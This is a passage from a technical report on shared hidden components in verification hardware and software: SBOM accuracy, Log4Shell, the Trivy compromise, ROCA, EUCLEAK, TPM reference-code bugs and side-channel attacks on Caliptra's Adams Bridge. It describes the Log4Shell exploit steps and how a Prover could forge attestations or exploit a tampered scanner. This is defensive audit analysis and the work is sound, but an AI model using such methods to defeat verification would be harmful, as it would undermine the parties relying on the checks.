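All three systems depend on the quality of their records. INDaaS could not have revealed the shared power source in Dublin, because Zhai found no systematic way to collect power data with widely available tools. CloudCanary found shared power sources, but it worked inside one company that had the relevant records. Even a provider willing to share its records may not know that two of its internet suppliers use the same undersea cable.

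The private comparison also relies on every firm following the rules. A provider could leave out some components to appear more independent, and the encryption would hide the omission. Zhai suggests making providers sign and keep the data they submit, so that an inspector can check it later. This may work for companies that fear losing customers, but rival states would have stronger reasons to cheat.

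Zhai also suggests having a security chip attest that the provider ran the correct program, but this wouldn't prove that the program's input covered every server.

INDaaS can miss shared software even when everyone reports honestly, because it identifies a package by its standard name and version number. Heartbleed was in every OpenSSL release from 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f, but INDaaS would count 1.0.1e and 1.0.1f as different components, so two vulnerable firms could have had no match for OpenSSL. INDaaS would also fail to match OpenSSL with its forks LibreSSL and BoringSSL, although they inherited most of the OpenSSL flaws that Blessing and colleagues checked. Ignoring version numbers would match the two OpenSSL releases, but it would also match a vulnerable release with a repaired one. Finding the forks would need a separate record of code families.

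If both firms had instead used exactly the same release in early 2014, the private comparison would have counted OpenSSL as one anonymous match among perhaps hundreds. A full audit would have listed it by name, but ranked it by size alongside every other library both systems used. Neither audit could have revealed that OpenSSL contained a serious flaw. Ranking by probability would not have helped much, because no one had a sensible estimate of the chance that an attacker would find an unreported bug.

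### Later work on private component lists

Interest in sharing component lists grew after Log4Shell in 2021, as did concern about what the lists reveal. In *Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange*, Abu Ishgair, Okafor and colleagues describe Petra, a system that lets vendors share lists with confidential parts redacted. The 2025 version of the paper reports less than 1 kilobyte of extra data per list.

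Other designs use zero-knowledge methods, which let someone prove a fact about data without revealing the data. With *zkSBOM*, a buyer can check a supplier's list of components for vulnerable ones without seeing the whole list. *VeriSBOM* (Castiglione, Ebrahimi and Khakpour, 2026) also uses zero-knowledge proofs to share lists that suppliers don't want to disclose in full.

These systems are mainly for a buyer dealing with a supplier, whereas INDaaS measures the overlap between competing suppliers. A buyer could use a tool like zkSBOM to check whether two suppliers use the same library with a known vulnerability. That would be more useful than a count of unnamed shared parts, but the buyer would have to know which library to ask about.

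Better cryptography cannot correct an inaccurate component list. Yu, Song and colleagues point out in *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation* that many companies use automatic tools to produce these lists, although hardly anyone had checked whether the tools were correct. Lists from different tools or sources are also hard to match, as Tate, Jones and colleagues discuss in *Comparing Bills of Materials*. INDaaS lets each firm use its own collection tools, but the firms must convert their records to a common format and, for a private comparison, use standard component names.

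## Log4Shell, 2021, and the move to lists of components

Log4j is a free Java library that programs use to record their own activity. When someone mistypes a password on a website, for example, the site's software may record the username and the time. Volunteers at the non-profit Apache Software Foundation maintain Log4j, and Java developers have built it into thousands of other packages. In December 2021 the public learned of Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that put hundreds of millions of devices at risk. As with Heartbleed, the devices' owners had to search for a library that many of them had never knowingly chosen.

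### How a logged string could run foreign code

Log4j did more than copy text into a file. If a message contained an expression in a special format, Log4j replaced the expression with a value that it looked up, such as the version of Java in use. In July 2013 the project accepted an outside contributor's code for a new kind of lookup. It used JNDI, a Java feature that can fetch data and program objects from other servers. An attack took four steps:

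1. The attacker types an expression containing the address of their own server into a field that the target is likely to log, such as a username box.
2. The target's software passes the text to Log4j, which treats it as a lookup request.
3. Log4j contacts the attacker's server, which replies with directions to a piece of Java code.
4. The target loads that code and runs it.

The attacker needed no password, and nobody at the target had to click on anything. The flaw's severity score in the US National Vulnerability Database is 10.0, the highest possible.

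The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that a reviewer with enough security experience could have spotted the problem in 2013, but the volunteers had no resources for such a review. Log4j's developers told the Board that automated security tests would not have caught the problem.

An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021. Apache's developers worked on the fix in public, as open-source projects often do. On 9 December a Chinese security firm posted a partly hidden screenshot of a working attack, and Apache released the fix a day later. Researchers then found more flaws in Log4j, and Apache published three more updates to the current version that month, so an owner who had updated promptly could still have been out of date a week later.

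The Board also raised a concern about Chinese rules that require companies to report flaws in their own network products to a government ministry within two days of discovery. It feared that the Chinese government could exploit these flaws before anyone had fixed them. The Board is an American body and offered no evidence that this had happened with Log4j, but any state that hears about flaws early could exploit them in the same way. If a Prover and a Verifier use the same library, the one that learns of a flaw first has an advantage until the other learns of it too.

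### Why owners could not find it

Google (2021) first counted 35,863 affected packages, more than 8% of those in Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages. That count included packages that used only log4j-api, a companion component that turned out not to contain the flaw. The revised count, for log4j-core alone, was over 17,000 packages, or roughly 4%. The average published flaw in Maven Central affected about half that share, and the median flaw affected less than 0.1%.

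Most of these packages contained Log4j as a transitive dependency. In Google's older, larger count, only around 7,000 packages depended on it directly. For more than 80%, the flawed code was more than one level down. Most had it five levels down, and a few nine. The percentages might differ for the revised set.

The depth of the dependencies also slowed the repair. Java developers usually name one exact version of each package they use. Suppose a billing program uses a reporting package, which uses a database package, which uses Log4j. The makers of the database package must first release a version with the new Log4j. The makers of the reporting package must then adopt that version and release their own before the billing program can get the fix in the normal way. JavaScript developers more often accept a range of versions, so their next build picks up a fix automatically, but it can pick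 up a new problem just as easily.

Some copies of Log4j were not in any list of dependencies. Java programs usually come as JAR files, archives much like ZIP files. A developer can unpack Log4j and put its files into their own JAR, and another developer can put that JAR inside a larger one. JFrog's *Log4j Vulnerability Alert* reports hundreds of exposed packages in Maven Central and warns that a search of declared dependencies does not find every copy. JFrog sells security software and was presenting its own scanning tools, but the problem follows from how JAR files work.

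False alarms were also a risk. One emergency remedy was to delete only the Log4j file that performed JNDI lookups. A product treated this way still contained a version number that any scanner would flag as vulnerable.

### The cost of the search

One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response to Log4Shell. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is more than 16 person-years. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j, but few organisations did.

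Attackers did less damage than many experts had predicted. By July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used the flaw, but it may have missed some, because many organisations did not record such attacks and most had no duty to report them. The Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

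Download figures are consistent with that forecast. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, reported in its *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) that developers downloaded more than 42 million vulnerable copies of Log4j in 2025, 13% of all Log4j downloads that year. Its earlier *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* put the number at about 40 million, with shares from 8% to 29% in the ten countries with the most developers.

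The 42 million downloads are not a count of vulnerable servers, because automated systems often download the same package every time they rebuild a program, and the three largest cloud providers account for over 86% of Maven Central's downloads. Scans by the security company Veracode, which covered 38,278 applications containing Log4j in late 2023, are a better guide to actual use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Fifths of Log4j Apps Use Vulnerable Versions* reports that 2.8% of these applications still had a version with Log4Shell, while 38% had a version with some known flaw. Organisations that pay for security scans are probably more careful than most, so the share elsewhere may have been higher.

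### What an SBOM contains

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. In principle, an owner with an SBOM for every product could have found Log4j with a text search. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported using one to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The Board blamed inconsistent field descriptions, missing version numbers and a lack of tools for reading the lists automatically.

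The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a minimum set of seven fields in 2021. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, explain the purpose of each. The example in this table is an invented entry for a power meter whose settings page uses Log4j:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Apache Software Foundation |
| Component name | log4j-core |
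| Version | 2.14.1 |
| Other unique identifier | A standard code combining the package's type, name and version |
| Dependency relationship | Included in the software for the settings page |
| Author of the SBOM | The maker of the power meter |
| Timestamp | 1 March 2021, 09:00 |

The dependency field is the most useful one for finding shared parts. It lets an auditor trace how a component entered each product and build a fault graph like those INDaaS used, which a flat list of names would not allow.

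The two dominant formats are the Linux Foundation's SPDX, which began as a way to track software licences, and CycloneDX, from the security group OWASP, which began as a way to track vulnerable components. Both can hold the seven fields and many optional ones, but different tools fill in different fields, so two valid files may still be hard to compare. *sbom-unifier* (2026) notes that no single tool fills in every field that SPDX defines.

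A tool can make an SBOM at several stages of a product's life:

| Starting point | How the tool makes the list | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | It reads the files in which developers declare the packages they need | The finished product may contain something else |
| Build | It records the packages that go into the product during the build | It needs access to the vendor's build system |
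| Finished binary | It searches the program for names, version numbers and familiar patterns of code | It often has to guess |
| Running system | It records which components the product loads | It misses components that do not load during the test |

Lists made from source code are widely used because they are easy to produce. But a Verifier that receives a sealed device can make only the last two kinds of list itself. For the others, it must trust the vendor and also trust that the device contains the software the vendor built from that source. That second assumption failed in the xz backdoor of 2024.

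### Lists for hardware and cryptography

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists a device's physical parts and who made them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a voluntary framework for HBOMs in 2023. If a network tap and a power meter used the same security chip, their HBOMs could reveal it. But two chips with different part numbers may contain the same licensed IP core, and an HBOM that stops at the part number would not show this.

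A cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM) lists the encryption methods, protocols, certificates and keys that a product uses. CycloneDX added support for CBOMs in 2024. Organisations mainly want them to find encryption that a future quantum computer could break, but they can also help show when products rely on the same standard. The SBOMs of the early Wi-Fi routers described above might have had few entries in common, but every CBOM would have included WEP.

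A CBOM would have been much less useful against Heartbleed. OpenSSL, GnuTLS and Microsoft's library all provided TLS, so products using them could have had nearly identical lists of protocols, although only OpenSSL had the flaw. An auditor therefore needs both the software list and the cryptographic list.

### Different tools, different lists

In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three popular SBOM tools on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. To have a correct answer to compare the tools against, they installed every project afresh and saved its lockfile, which records the exact version of every package installed, including transitive dependencies. They then measured the share of those packages that each tool listed, after correcting for differences in how the tools wrote the names.

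| Tool | JavaScript packages listed | Rust packages listed |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| cdxgen | 98.72% to 99.91% | 99.34% to 100% |

When Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, Trivy and Syft produced empty SBOMs. Two products with empty SBOMs have no listed components in common, so a careless comparison could score them as independent. An audit should reject empty SBOMs or record the result as "could not tell".

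Incomplete lists also make it harder to find a shared library than a single component, because the shared library has to appear in both products' lists. If each figure in the table is the chance that a tool lists any given package, and omissions in the two products are unrelated, the chance of seeing a library that two JavaScript products share is 0.3271 × 0.3271, or about 11%, with Trivy. The chance is about 97% with cdxgen at the lower end of its range.

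Prado and colleagues found that most disagreements between tools were systematic and came from different assumptions about what belongs in an SBOM. For example, one tool might leave out packages that only a product's developers use, while another includes them. Both choices can be reasonable, so fixing bugs would not make the lists agree. Prado and colleagues want the standards to settle such questions. For an audit of two products, the simplest precaution is to use the same tool with the same settings on both, then repeat the comparison with a different tool.

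*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) shows that Trivy and Syft can produce identical, accurate and complete lists when they have suitable lockfiles. This more optimistic result can be reconciled with *Mind the Gap* because *A Reality Check* concentrated on package managers whose lockfiles both tools could read. It also had to strip some platform details from the names of Ruby packages before the lists matched. Its result is best read as what the tools can do under favourable conditions, while *Mind the Gap* is closer to what an auditor would get from a mixed set of popular projects.

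Bhuiyan and colleagues covered more languages, comparing the SBOMs that GitHub generates for 10,000 popular projects in ten languages with lists from Syft, Trivy and a Microsoft tool. None of GitHub's lists met the full NTIA minimum, because all lacked the supplier's name. That omission makes it harder to tell an original from a modified copy distributed by someone else.

Missing or imprecise version numbers also caused problems. GitHub's lists included transitive dependencies only where the package that depended on them had a version number. Syft and Trivy often listed components without a precise version, and without one an auditor can't tell whether a known flaw applies. Bhuiyan and colleagues could match GitHub's lists to more known vulnerabilities than the other tools' lists in nearly every language, but a higher count is not necessarily more accurate.

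Both large studies used open-source projects, and Prado and colleagues also gave the tools fresh lockfiles. The tools would probably do worse on the software in a security chip or a network tap, which is usually closed and often written in C, a language with no standard package manager.

### Parts that leave no entry

Even a tool that reads every lockfile will miss components that never went through a package manager. A programmer may copy a few hundred lines from a library into their own program, and nothing in the project's records connects the program to the library. Searching for similar code can find such copies, but only if the auditor has the program's source code or a binary that still resembles the original.

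Static linking has a similar effect on finished products. It builds a library's code into the program in advance, instead of having the program load the library from a separate file when it runs. A search of the device's files by name won't find the library because it has no file of its own, though a source list may still include it.

SBOMs list renamed forks under their own names, so comparing SBOMs would miss the link between OpenSSL and BoringSSL. INDaaS would have missed it too. The seven NTIA fields don't include a component's ancestry. CycloneDX has an optional field for it, which helps only when the SBOM's author knows the history and fills it in.

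Firmware, the built-in software that operates a device's hardware, combines several of these problems. Vendors often deliver it as one large file, sometimes encrypted, with every library statically linked. The device maker may have bought part of it from a chip supplier without getting the source code, so even an honest maker may produce an incomplete list.

Java4Shell, a flaw made public in November 2026, exposed another gap. It is in OpenJDK, the free software that runs most Java applications. Given a certain kind of malformed input, a fast OpenJDK routine for decoding Base64, a common way of writing data as text, writes up to 62 bytes past the end of its allotted memory. The security firm Calif showed that an attacker could use this to run their own code. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that tools that scan dependencies won't find Java4Shell, because OpenJDK is the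 platform an application runs on, not a library inside it. CISA also warned that copies of Java bundled with other products may be missing from inventories.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps* lists ten affected versions of Java from eight organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft, SAP, Red Hat and Oracle. All ten versions belong to one code family and had the same faulty decoder, so switching brands among them gave no protection.

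The routine needs special instructions found in recent server chips from Intel and AMD, so servers with ARM-based chips were safe. Buying from both Intel and AMD would not have helped, since both support the same instructions. Owners needed to know the Java version and processor model to work out which machines were exposed, and a software list alone does not provide both. As of 18 November there were no reports of real attacks.

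### Disclosure rules in late 2026

The American push for SBOMs began before Log4Shell, although Sonatype credits the flaw with sparking SBOM mandates. President Biden signed an executive order in May 2021, seven months before the flaw became public, that made SBOMs part of the government's plans for buying software. The NTIA published its seven fields that July. Log4Shell made the case for these measures much easier to explain.

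In 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain a standard declaration from software suppliers that they followed secure development practices, and allowed agencies to ask for SBOMs as well. It withdrew that policy in January 2026 and left each agency to decide what to require. Agencies can still demand SBOMs in their contracts, and the new policy also mentions HBOMs, but suppliers face no uniform federal duty to provide either. Separately, draft technical guidance from CISA, dated August 2025, would add several fields to the minimum contents of an SBOM, including a digital fingerprint of each component and the name of the tool that made the list.

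The European Union has moved in the other direction. Its Cyber Resilience Act took effect in stages:

- **December 2024:** The law entered into force.
- **September 2026:** Manufacturers had to start reporting flaws that attackers were actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents.
- **December 2027:** Most of the remaining duties begin, including the duty to draw up an SBOM for products with digital elements sold in the EU.

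The law requires an SBOM to cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", meaning those that the manufacturer chose directly. In Google's older count, about four in five of the packages affected by Log4Shell did not depend on Log4j directly. If commercial products are similar, SBOMs that met only this minimum would omit Log4j for most affected products.

Manufacturers do not have to publish their SBOMs either, although market regulators can ask for them. The law also exempts products made exclusively for national security or defence, which might include devices built to check compliance with a treaty. States that want full component lists for verification equipment would therefore have to require them in their agreement or the purchase contracts.

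### The Trivy compromise, March 2026

Trivy, one of the tools in the studies above, was itself attacked. Aqua Security, which maintains it, reports that an attacker regained access to its systems after the company first tried to shut them out. On 22 March 2026 the attacker published two malicious copies of Trivy, labelled 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, on Docker Hub, a public site from which many automated systems download software. Later that day the attacker made some of Aqua's private code public. Aqua also reports that the security firm Wiz found a parallel attack on an automated component for running another scanner, KICS.

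Aqua's account of its own failure is enough to show the danger. People run scanners on code they want to protect, and often give the scanners access to passwords for the systems that build it. An organisation whose systems automatically fetched the newest version of Trivy could have let the attacker in by running its own security check.

A tampered scanner could also produce false results in verification. If a Prover and a Verifier both used it to examine a network tap, the attacker could make it leave the same component out of both lists. The two parties would then agree that the component was not there. A blind spot in an untampered scanner could have the same result.

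This is a realistic worry because there are few popular tools. *Propagation Model for SSC attacks* (2026) selected Syft, Trivy, cdxgen and Grype for an experiment because they are among the most used open-source tools. Grype looks for known flaws in lists that Syft has made. An auditor who ran both would have used two tools, but Grype would miss any library that Syft had missed.

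## Reference code and reused designs in security chips, 2017 to 2026

A component list may name the security chip in a device without showing whose code and circuit designs are inside it. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly found flaws in code that several makers of security products shared. One library contained a flaw for about 14 years, while laboratories certified the chips running it as highly secure.

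### What a TPM signs

A trusted platform module (TPM) stores a computer's secret keys and does cryptographic work for its operating system. It can be a separate chip, part of the processor, or a program that imitates a chip. Most PCs and servers have one, and Windows 11 has required one since its release in 2021.

A TPM can attest to the software on a computer in four steps:

1. When the computer starts, a piece of code that nobody can change calculates a digital fingerprint of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it.
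2. The TPM stores the fingerprints. Later programs can add to the record but can't rewrite it.
3. On request, the TPM signs the record with a private key that should never leave it.
4. The person who asked checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.

The unchangeable code and the TPM together form the computer's root of trust. An AI chip can have its own root of trust that does both jobs. The first of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe would rely on such a root of trust to sign records of the chip's work, so a Prover that obtained the signing key could forge those records.

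The Prover also owns the data centre. Many attacks on security chips require holding the chip and measuring it with special equipment, so they pose little risk to an ordinary laptop owner. But a Prover may have thousands of chips and months to work on them.

### ROCA, 2017: weak keys from one library

The German company Infineon is one of the largest makers of security chips. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that an Infineon library had been producing weak keys for RSA, a widely used method for encryption and signatures.

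An RSA private key comes from two large prime numbers, and the public key contains their product. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from the product should be practically impossible. Infineon's library generated primes with a hidden pattern, and an attacker who knew the pattern could recover them from the public key alone, without physical access to the device.

Nemec and colleagues estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost $40 to $80 in rented computing time, and a 2,048-bit key $20,000 to $40,000. Because each TPM has its own keys, forging attestations from 1,000 TPMs with 2,048-bit keys would have cost $20 million to $40 million, which a government could afford.

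The library was in smart cards, login devices and TPMs, many of them sold under other companies' names. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu all had to publish updates or guidance. SecurityWeek lists Estonia's national identity cards and Gemalto smart cards among the affected products. Nemec and colleagues confirmed about 760,000 weak keys and thought the true number might be a hundred or a thousand times higher. Devices with the flaw had been passing American and international security certifications since at least 2012.

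The pattern that weakened the keys also made them easy to recognise. Nemec and colleagues released a quick test that needs only a public key, and they believe it makes practically no mistakes. A Verifier could have run it on a key from every device in a data centre to find those using Infineon's library, whatever their brand, without opening a device or asking the maker for an SBOM. Most shared code leaves no such mark on its output, so tests like this can supplement component lists but not replace them.

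One suggested remedy was to switch the affected devices to elliptic-curve keys, a newer alternative to RSA. Infineon's library also supported these keys, and Nemec and colleagues had found no fault in how it generated them.

### EUCLEAK, 2024: a flaw that 80 evaluations missed

The elliptic-curve code had a different flaw, which was already there in 2017. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, found it in the part of the library that makes signatures. For each signature, the chip picked a one-time secret number and did a calculation whose duration depended on that number. Roche, of the French security laboratory NinjaLab, recorded a chip's electromagnetic emissions with a small probe and used the timing differences to recover its private key.

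The attack required a few minutes with the chip, then about a day of computing. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. Roche advised people to keep using affected login keys, since stealing and opening one is much harder than tricking someone out of a password. This reassurance would not apply to a Prover with its own chips, which would not need to steal them.

Roche carried out the full attack on a smart card from the Chinese company Feitian and on a YubiKey, a popular login key from Yubico. He then observed the same leak in two newer Infineon products, one of them a TPM. As far as he knew, every existing version of the library was vulnerable. Swissbit confirmed in *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) that its iShield login keys were also affected.

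Between 2010 and 2024, Infineon's chips and the vulnerable part of the library went through about 80 evaluations under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme in which accredited laboratories try to break a product. If each evaluation had had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been under 2% (0.95<sup>80</sup>). So either each evaluation was very unlikely to find the flaw, or the laboratories missed it for a shared reason. A Verifier should not treat 80 certificates for similar products as 80 pieces of independent evidence.

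Infineon confirmed in July 2024 that it had a tested patch. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products certified by Germany's federal security office apparently had to be recertified with updated software.

Roche's work also offers a way to spot shared code in a sealed chip. He couldn't choose the keys inside a YubiKey, so he looked for a programmable product with a similar Infineon chip and bought the Feitian card. The two products had different versions of the library, but their emissions while signing looked very similar, which encouraged him to study the card first. Yubico moved to a different cryptographic library in May 2024, and Roche could tell from the emissions of newly bought YubiKeys that the vulnerable code was gone. An auditor with the right equipment could compare a network tap and a power meter in the same way.

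### The TPM reference code, 2023

ROCA and EUCLEAK spread because companies bought chips from the same supplier, while two other flaws spread through the reference code published with the TPM 2.0 standard. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), a non-profit industry body, maintains the standard and publishes the code. The French security firm Quarkslab found both errors in the function that decrypts data sent to the TPM.

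The data begins with two bytes that give its length, and the function handled them badly:

- **Reading too far:** The function read the two bytes without first checking that they were there. If they were missing, it read whatever was next in memory.
- **Writing too far:** After reading the length, the function forgot to subtract those two bytes from the space that remained. If 100 bytes were left including the length, only 98 could be data, but the function accepted 100. It could then write two bytes past the end of the command.

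Like Heartbleed, this was a failure to check a stated length properly, but the overrun was far smaller. Its consequences depended on how each vendor had arranged the surrounding memory. Microsoft's virtual TPM filled unused space with zeros, so the first error revealed only zeros. VMware's virtual TPM could reveal data left over from the previous command. Microsoft rated the second error as low-risk for its cloud systems because its engineers had found no reliable way to exploit two bytes. Quarkslab was more concerned because two of its researchers had earlier taken control of a Google security chip by overwriting a single byte.

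Every virtual TPM that Quarkslab tested had both errors. The results for hardware were much more mixed, as vendors' reports in CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM2.0 implementations vulnerable to memory corruption* (2023) show:

| TPM | Type | Result in 2023 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Hyper-V | Virtual | Vulnerable | Quarkslab |
| VMware Workstation | Virtual | Vulnerable | Quarkslab |
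| libtpms, used by QEMU and VirtualBox | Virtual | Vulnerable | Both |
| Parallels Desktop | Virtual | Vulnerable | CERT Coordination Center |
| Nuvoton, an older chip | Hardware | Vulnerable | Quarkslab |
| Nuvoton, current chips | Hardware | Not affected | CERT Coordination Center |
| STMicroelectronics | Hardware | Not affected, but some older chips may enter a failure mode | CERT Coordination Center |
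| Infineon, Microchip, Nations | Hardware | Not affected | CERT Coordination Center |
| Intel | Built into its platforms | Not affected | CERT Coordination Center |
| AMD | Built into its processors | Unknown | CERT Coordination Center |

Some of the copying was indirect. Google Cloud's virtual TPM came from code that IBM had published after extracting it automatically from the text of the standard. Red Hat and SUSE were affected because they distributed libtpms. An SBOM for either company's system might list libtpms, but an auditor would need to know where libtpms came from to connect it with Microsoft's product.

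The hardware results are encouraging because chips that followed the same standard did not all fail in the same way, but nearly all of these results come from the vendors themselves. Quarkslab tried to examine several firmware updates for hardware TPMs and found that they were encrypted. Infineon, Microchip and STMicroelectronics reported that they had reviewed their code and tested their chips, which is stronger evidence than a denial alone.

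The labels in the CERT list can also be misleading, and a program that compared only the labels would get both Nuvoton and NetBSD wrong. CERT labels Nuvoton "not affected", although Nuvoton admits in its own statement that some discontinued chips may enter a failure mode. In Quarkslab's test, one Nuvoton chip stopped responding until the computer had a hard reboot. CERT labels the NetBSD operating system "affected", but its developers wrote that they don't ship the reference code.

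The CERT Coordination Center suggested that users with high security needs use TPM attestation to detect tampering. It also warned that an attacker's code inside a TPM might be invisible to the rest of the computer. Attestation from that TPM would then be weak evidence, because the attacker could interfere with the part that signs it. A Verifier would want a check from a device with a different root of trust.

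### The next reference-code flaw, 2025

In June 2025 another reading error in the TCG's reference code became public. This time AMD stated, in *TPM Reference Implementation*, that it believes the flaw affects the TPM built into its processors. An attacker might be able to read data stored in the TPM or stop the TPM from working.

Infineon reported its TPMs unaffected in 2023 but was listed as affected this time. According to a CERT Coordination Center note by Sarvepalli, Infineon stated in October 2025 that the flaw might affect two of its TPM models with older firmware. CERT had notified the company in February.

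Infineon may still have been correct in 2023 when it said that its chips rejected one kind of faulty command and that their internal data structure blocked the other. Even so, the chips may have contained similar code that the data structure made harmless. The 2025 result suggests that at least some of Infineon's firmware was derived from the reference code. Being "not affected" by one flaw is therefore poor evidence that a product is independent. An auditor should ask each vendor whether it has ever used the reference code and which parts it has rewritten.

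### Caliptra: a root of trust to build into other chips

Caliptra's makers want chip companies to share the same circuit as well as reference code. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, which is part of the CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group under the Linux Foundation. Caliptra is an IP core with its own firmware, and anyone can inspect or use it for free. It takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre of a chip.

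CHIPS Alliance (2025) describes what it does when a chip starts:

1. Caliptra runs code that the factory built permanently into the chip, and checks that its own updatable firmware is genuine.
2. It creates cryptographic keys from a secret unique to that chip. These give the chip an identity.
3. The rest of the chip sends Caliptra fingerprints of the software and settings it is about to use, and Caliptra stores them.
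4. When someone asks for an attestation, Caliptra signs the fingerprints.

Caliptra creates its identity keys less than 200 milliseconds into this process. A chip maker can use Caliptra in passive mode, where it supplies identity and signatures while the company's own security hardware handles updates and recovery. Alternatively, it can use the larger Caliptra Subsystem, which also handles updates and recovery and includes a controller for the company's own firmware.

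Companies are meant to adopt Caliptra's reference code "as-is, without modification". They still have to do the physical layout, choose some of the analog parts and protect the secrets during manufacture. Two chips with Caliptra would therefore have the same logic but could differ in how much information leaks through their power use.

Sharing the logic makes a thorough inspection worth paying for. Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to examine Caliptra version 0.9 in August and September 2023. *Public Report* (2023) lists 26 vulnerabilities and notes that Caliptra's developers addressed them before publication. Without the review, every company that used that version could have inherited them. The review doesn't settle whether one closely inspected root of trust is safer than several separate ones.

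### Where Caliptra is in use

Under Caliptra's specification, Google and Microsoft are committed to using it in chips for their own clouds, and AMD to using it in server products. Saarinen (2025) states in *Why 'Adams Bridge' Leaks* that commercial data-centre chips already contained version 1.0. These sources identify companies and types of chip rather than individual chip models, so an inspector cannot tell from them whether a particular AI chip contains Caliptra.

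Besides processors, the project's specification covers graphics processors, which do most AI work, as well as network cards and storage drives. Version 2.0 adds memory modules and power supplies. Caliptra 2.1 includes a system for managing the encryption keys of storage drives, which Microsoft, Google and the storage companies Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm developed.

If these plans succeed, an AI chip, its network card and its power supply could all use the same design, Caliptra, to sign their records. A flaw in Caliptra could then let a Prover falsify all three sets of records, even if the devices came from different companies and used different keys.

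Control over the design is concentrated too. The four founding companies settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to the CHIPS Alliance project presentation *Caliptra*. All four are American. Other countries can read the source code, but they might object to a treaty that depended on changes those companies approve.

### Power analysis of Adams Bridge

Caliptra 2.0 added Adams Bridge, a circuit that makes signatures with ML-DSA, a method designed to withstand future quantum computers. Caliptra uses these signatures to certify a chip's identity, so anyone who stole the signing key could issue convincing certificates for false firmware.

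A circuit's power use varies slightly with the numbers it processes. In January 2025, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh reported in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA* that they could recover parts of the secret key from 10,000 power measurements, with a 99.99% success rate. They argue that an attacker could work out the rest of the key from those parts. Earlier attacks on comparable circuits needed 50,000 to 350,000 measurements.

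Karabulut and Azarderakhsh traced the leak to a step that Adams Bridge's designers had customised for speed. A safety feature that erases secrets from the circuit's memory made the leak easier to exploit. They assumed an attacker who had physical access and could choose what the chip signed. A Prover would clearly have physical access, and might be able to choose what the chip signed by loading different firmware.

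Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University in Finland, pointed out that this attack was on an early, "unprotected" version. The attack also doesn't affect chips with Caliptra 1.0, which lacked Adams Bridge. But Saarinen then announced work on ways to break the partly protected version.

This protection, called masking, splits a secret number into two random shares, so that an attacker who measures only one learns nothing useful. In a simplified version that adds the shares and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23, the secret 7 could become 19 and 11, because 19 + 11 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 7. The circuit calculates with the shares separately and picks new ones each time.

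Masking needs extra circuitry, and the designers of Adams Bridge did not mask everything. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) describes a central ML-DSA calculation with eight layers. The circuit masks the first layer, then combines the shares and does the other seven on the unmasked number. In those seven layers it relies on shuffling the operations, with 64 possible orders per layer. The designers had written that some leakage "naturally emerges in the unmasked layers".

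Several papers have since criticised this compromise:

- Saarinen examined the design files and found that the circuit did not split the signing key into shares in the way full masking requires, according to *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026).
- *Machine-Checked Cardinality Bounds for Masked Barrett Reduction* (2026) reports 8,487 points in the design where the paths of two shares meet. It also cites a related attack that recovered the whole key under what it calls realistic noise.
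- *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware* (2026) notes that the vendor regards some of the weak points as intentional trade-offs.

These are weaker evidence than several independent attacks on finished chips would be. *Machine-Checked Cardinality Bounds* is part of a five-paper series that seems to include the other 2026 papers, so their agreement counts for less than it appears to. A point where two shares meet is only a possible leak, and someone has to measure the circuit to learn how much information the point reveals.

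CHIPS Alliance released Caliptra 2.1 in October 2025 with a new version of the circuit, Adams Bridge 2.0. CHIPS Alliance (2025) states that the new version has countermeasures against this kind of attack for both ML-DSA and ML-KEM, a related method for exchanging keys, but it is less clear how complete they are. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* describes masking across several stages of one calculation in version 2.0. However, the partly masked circuit in *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking* also handles ML-KEM, which the first release did not, so some of that criticism probably applies to version 2.0 too.

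A company can't add the new circuit to a chip it has already made. A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) for verification equipment should therefore record which releases of Caliptra and Adams Bridge each chip uses. The entry "Contains Caliptra" would apply equally to chips without the signature circuit, chips with the unprotected one and chips with later countermeasures.

### Licensed processor cores

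Caliptra runs its firmware on a reused processor core, VeeR. A company that chooses Caliptra also depends on VeeR, and a flaw in the core could affect every chip that contains it.

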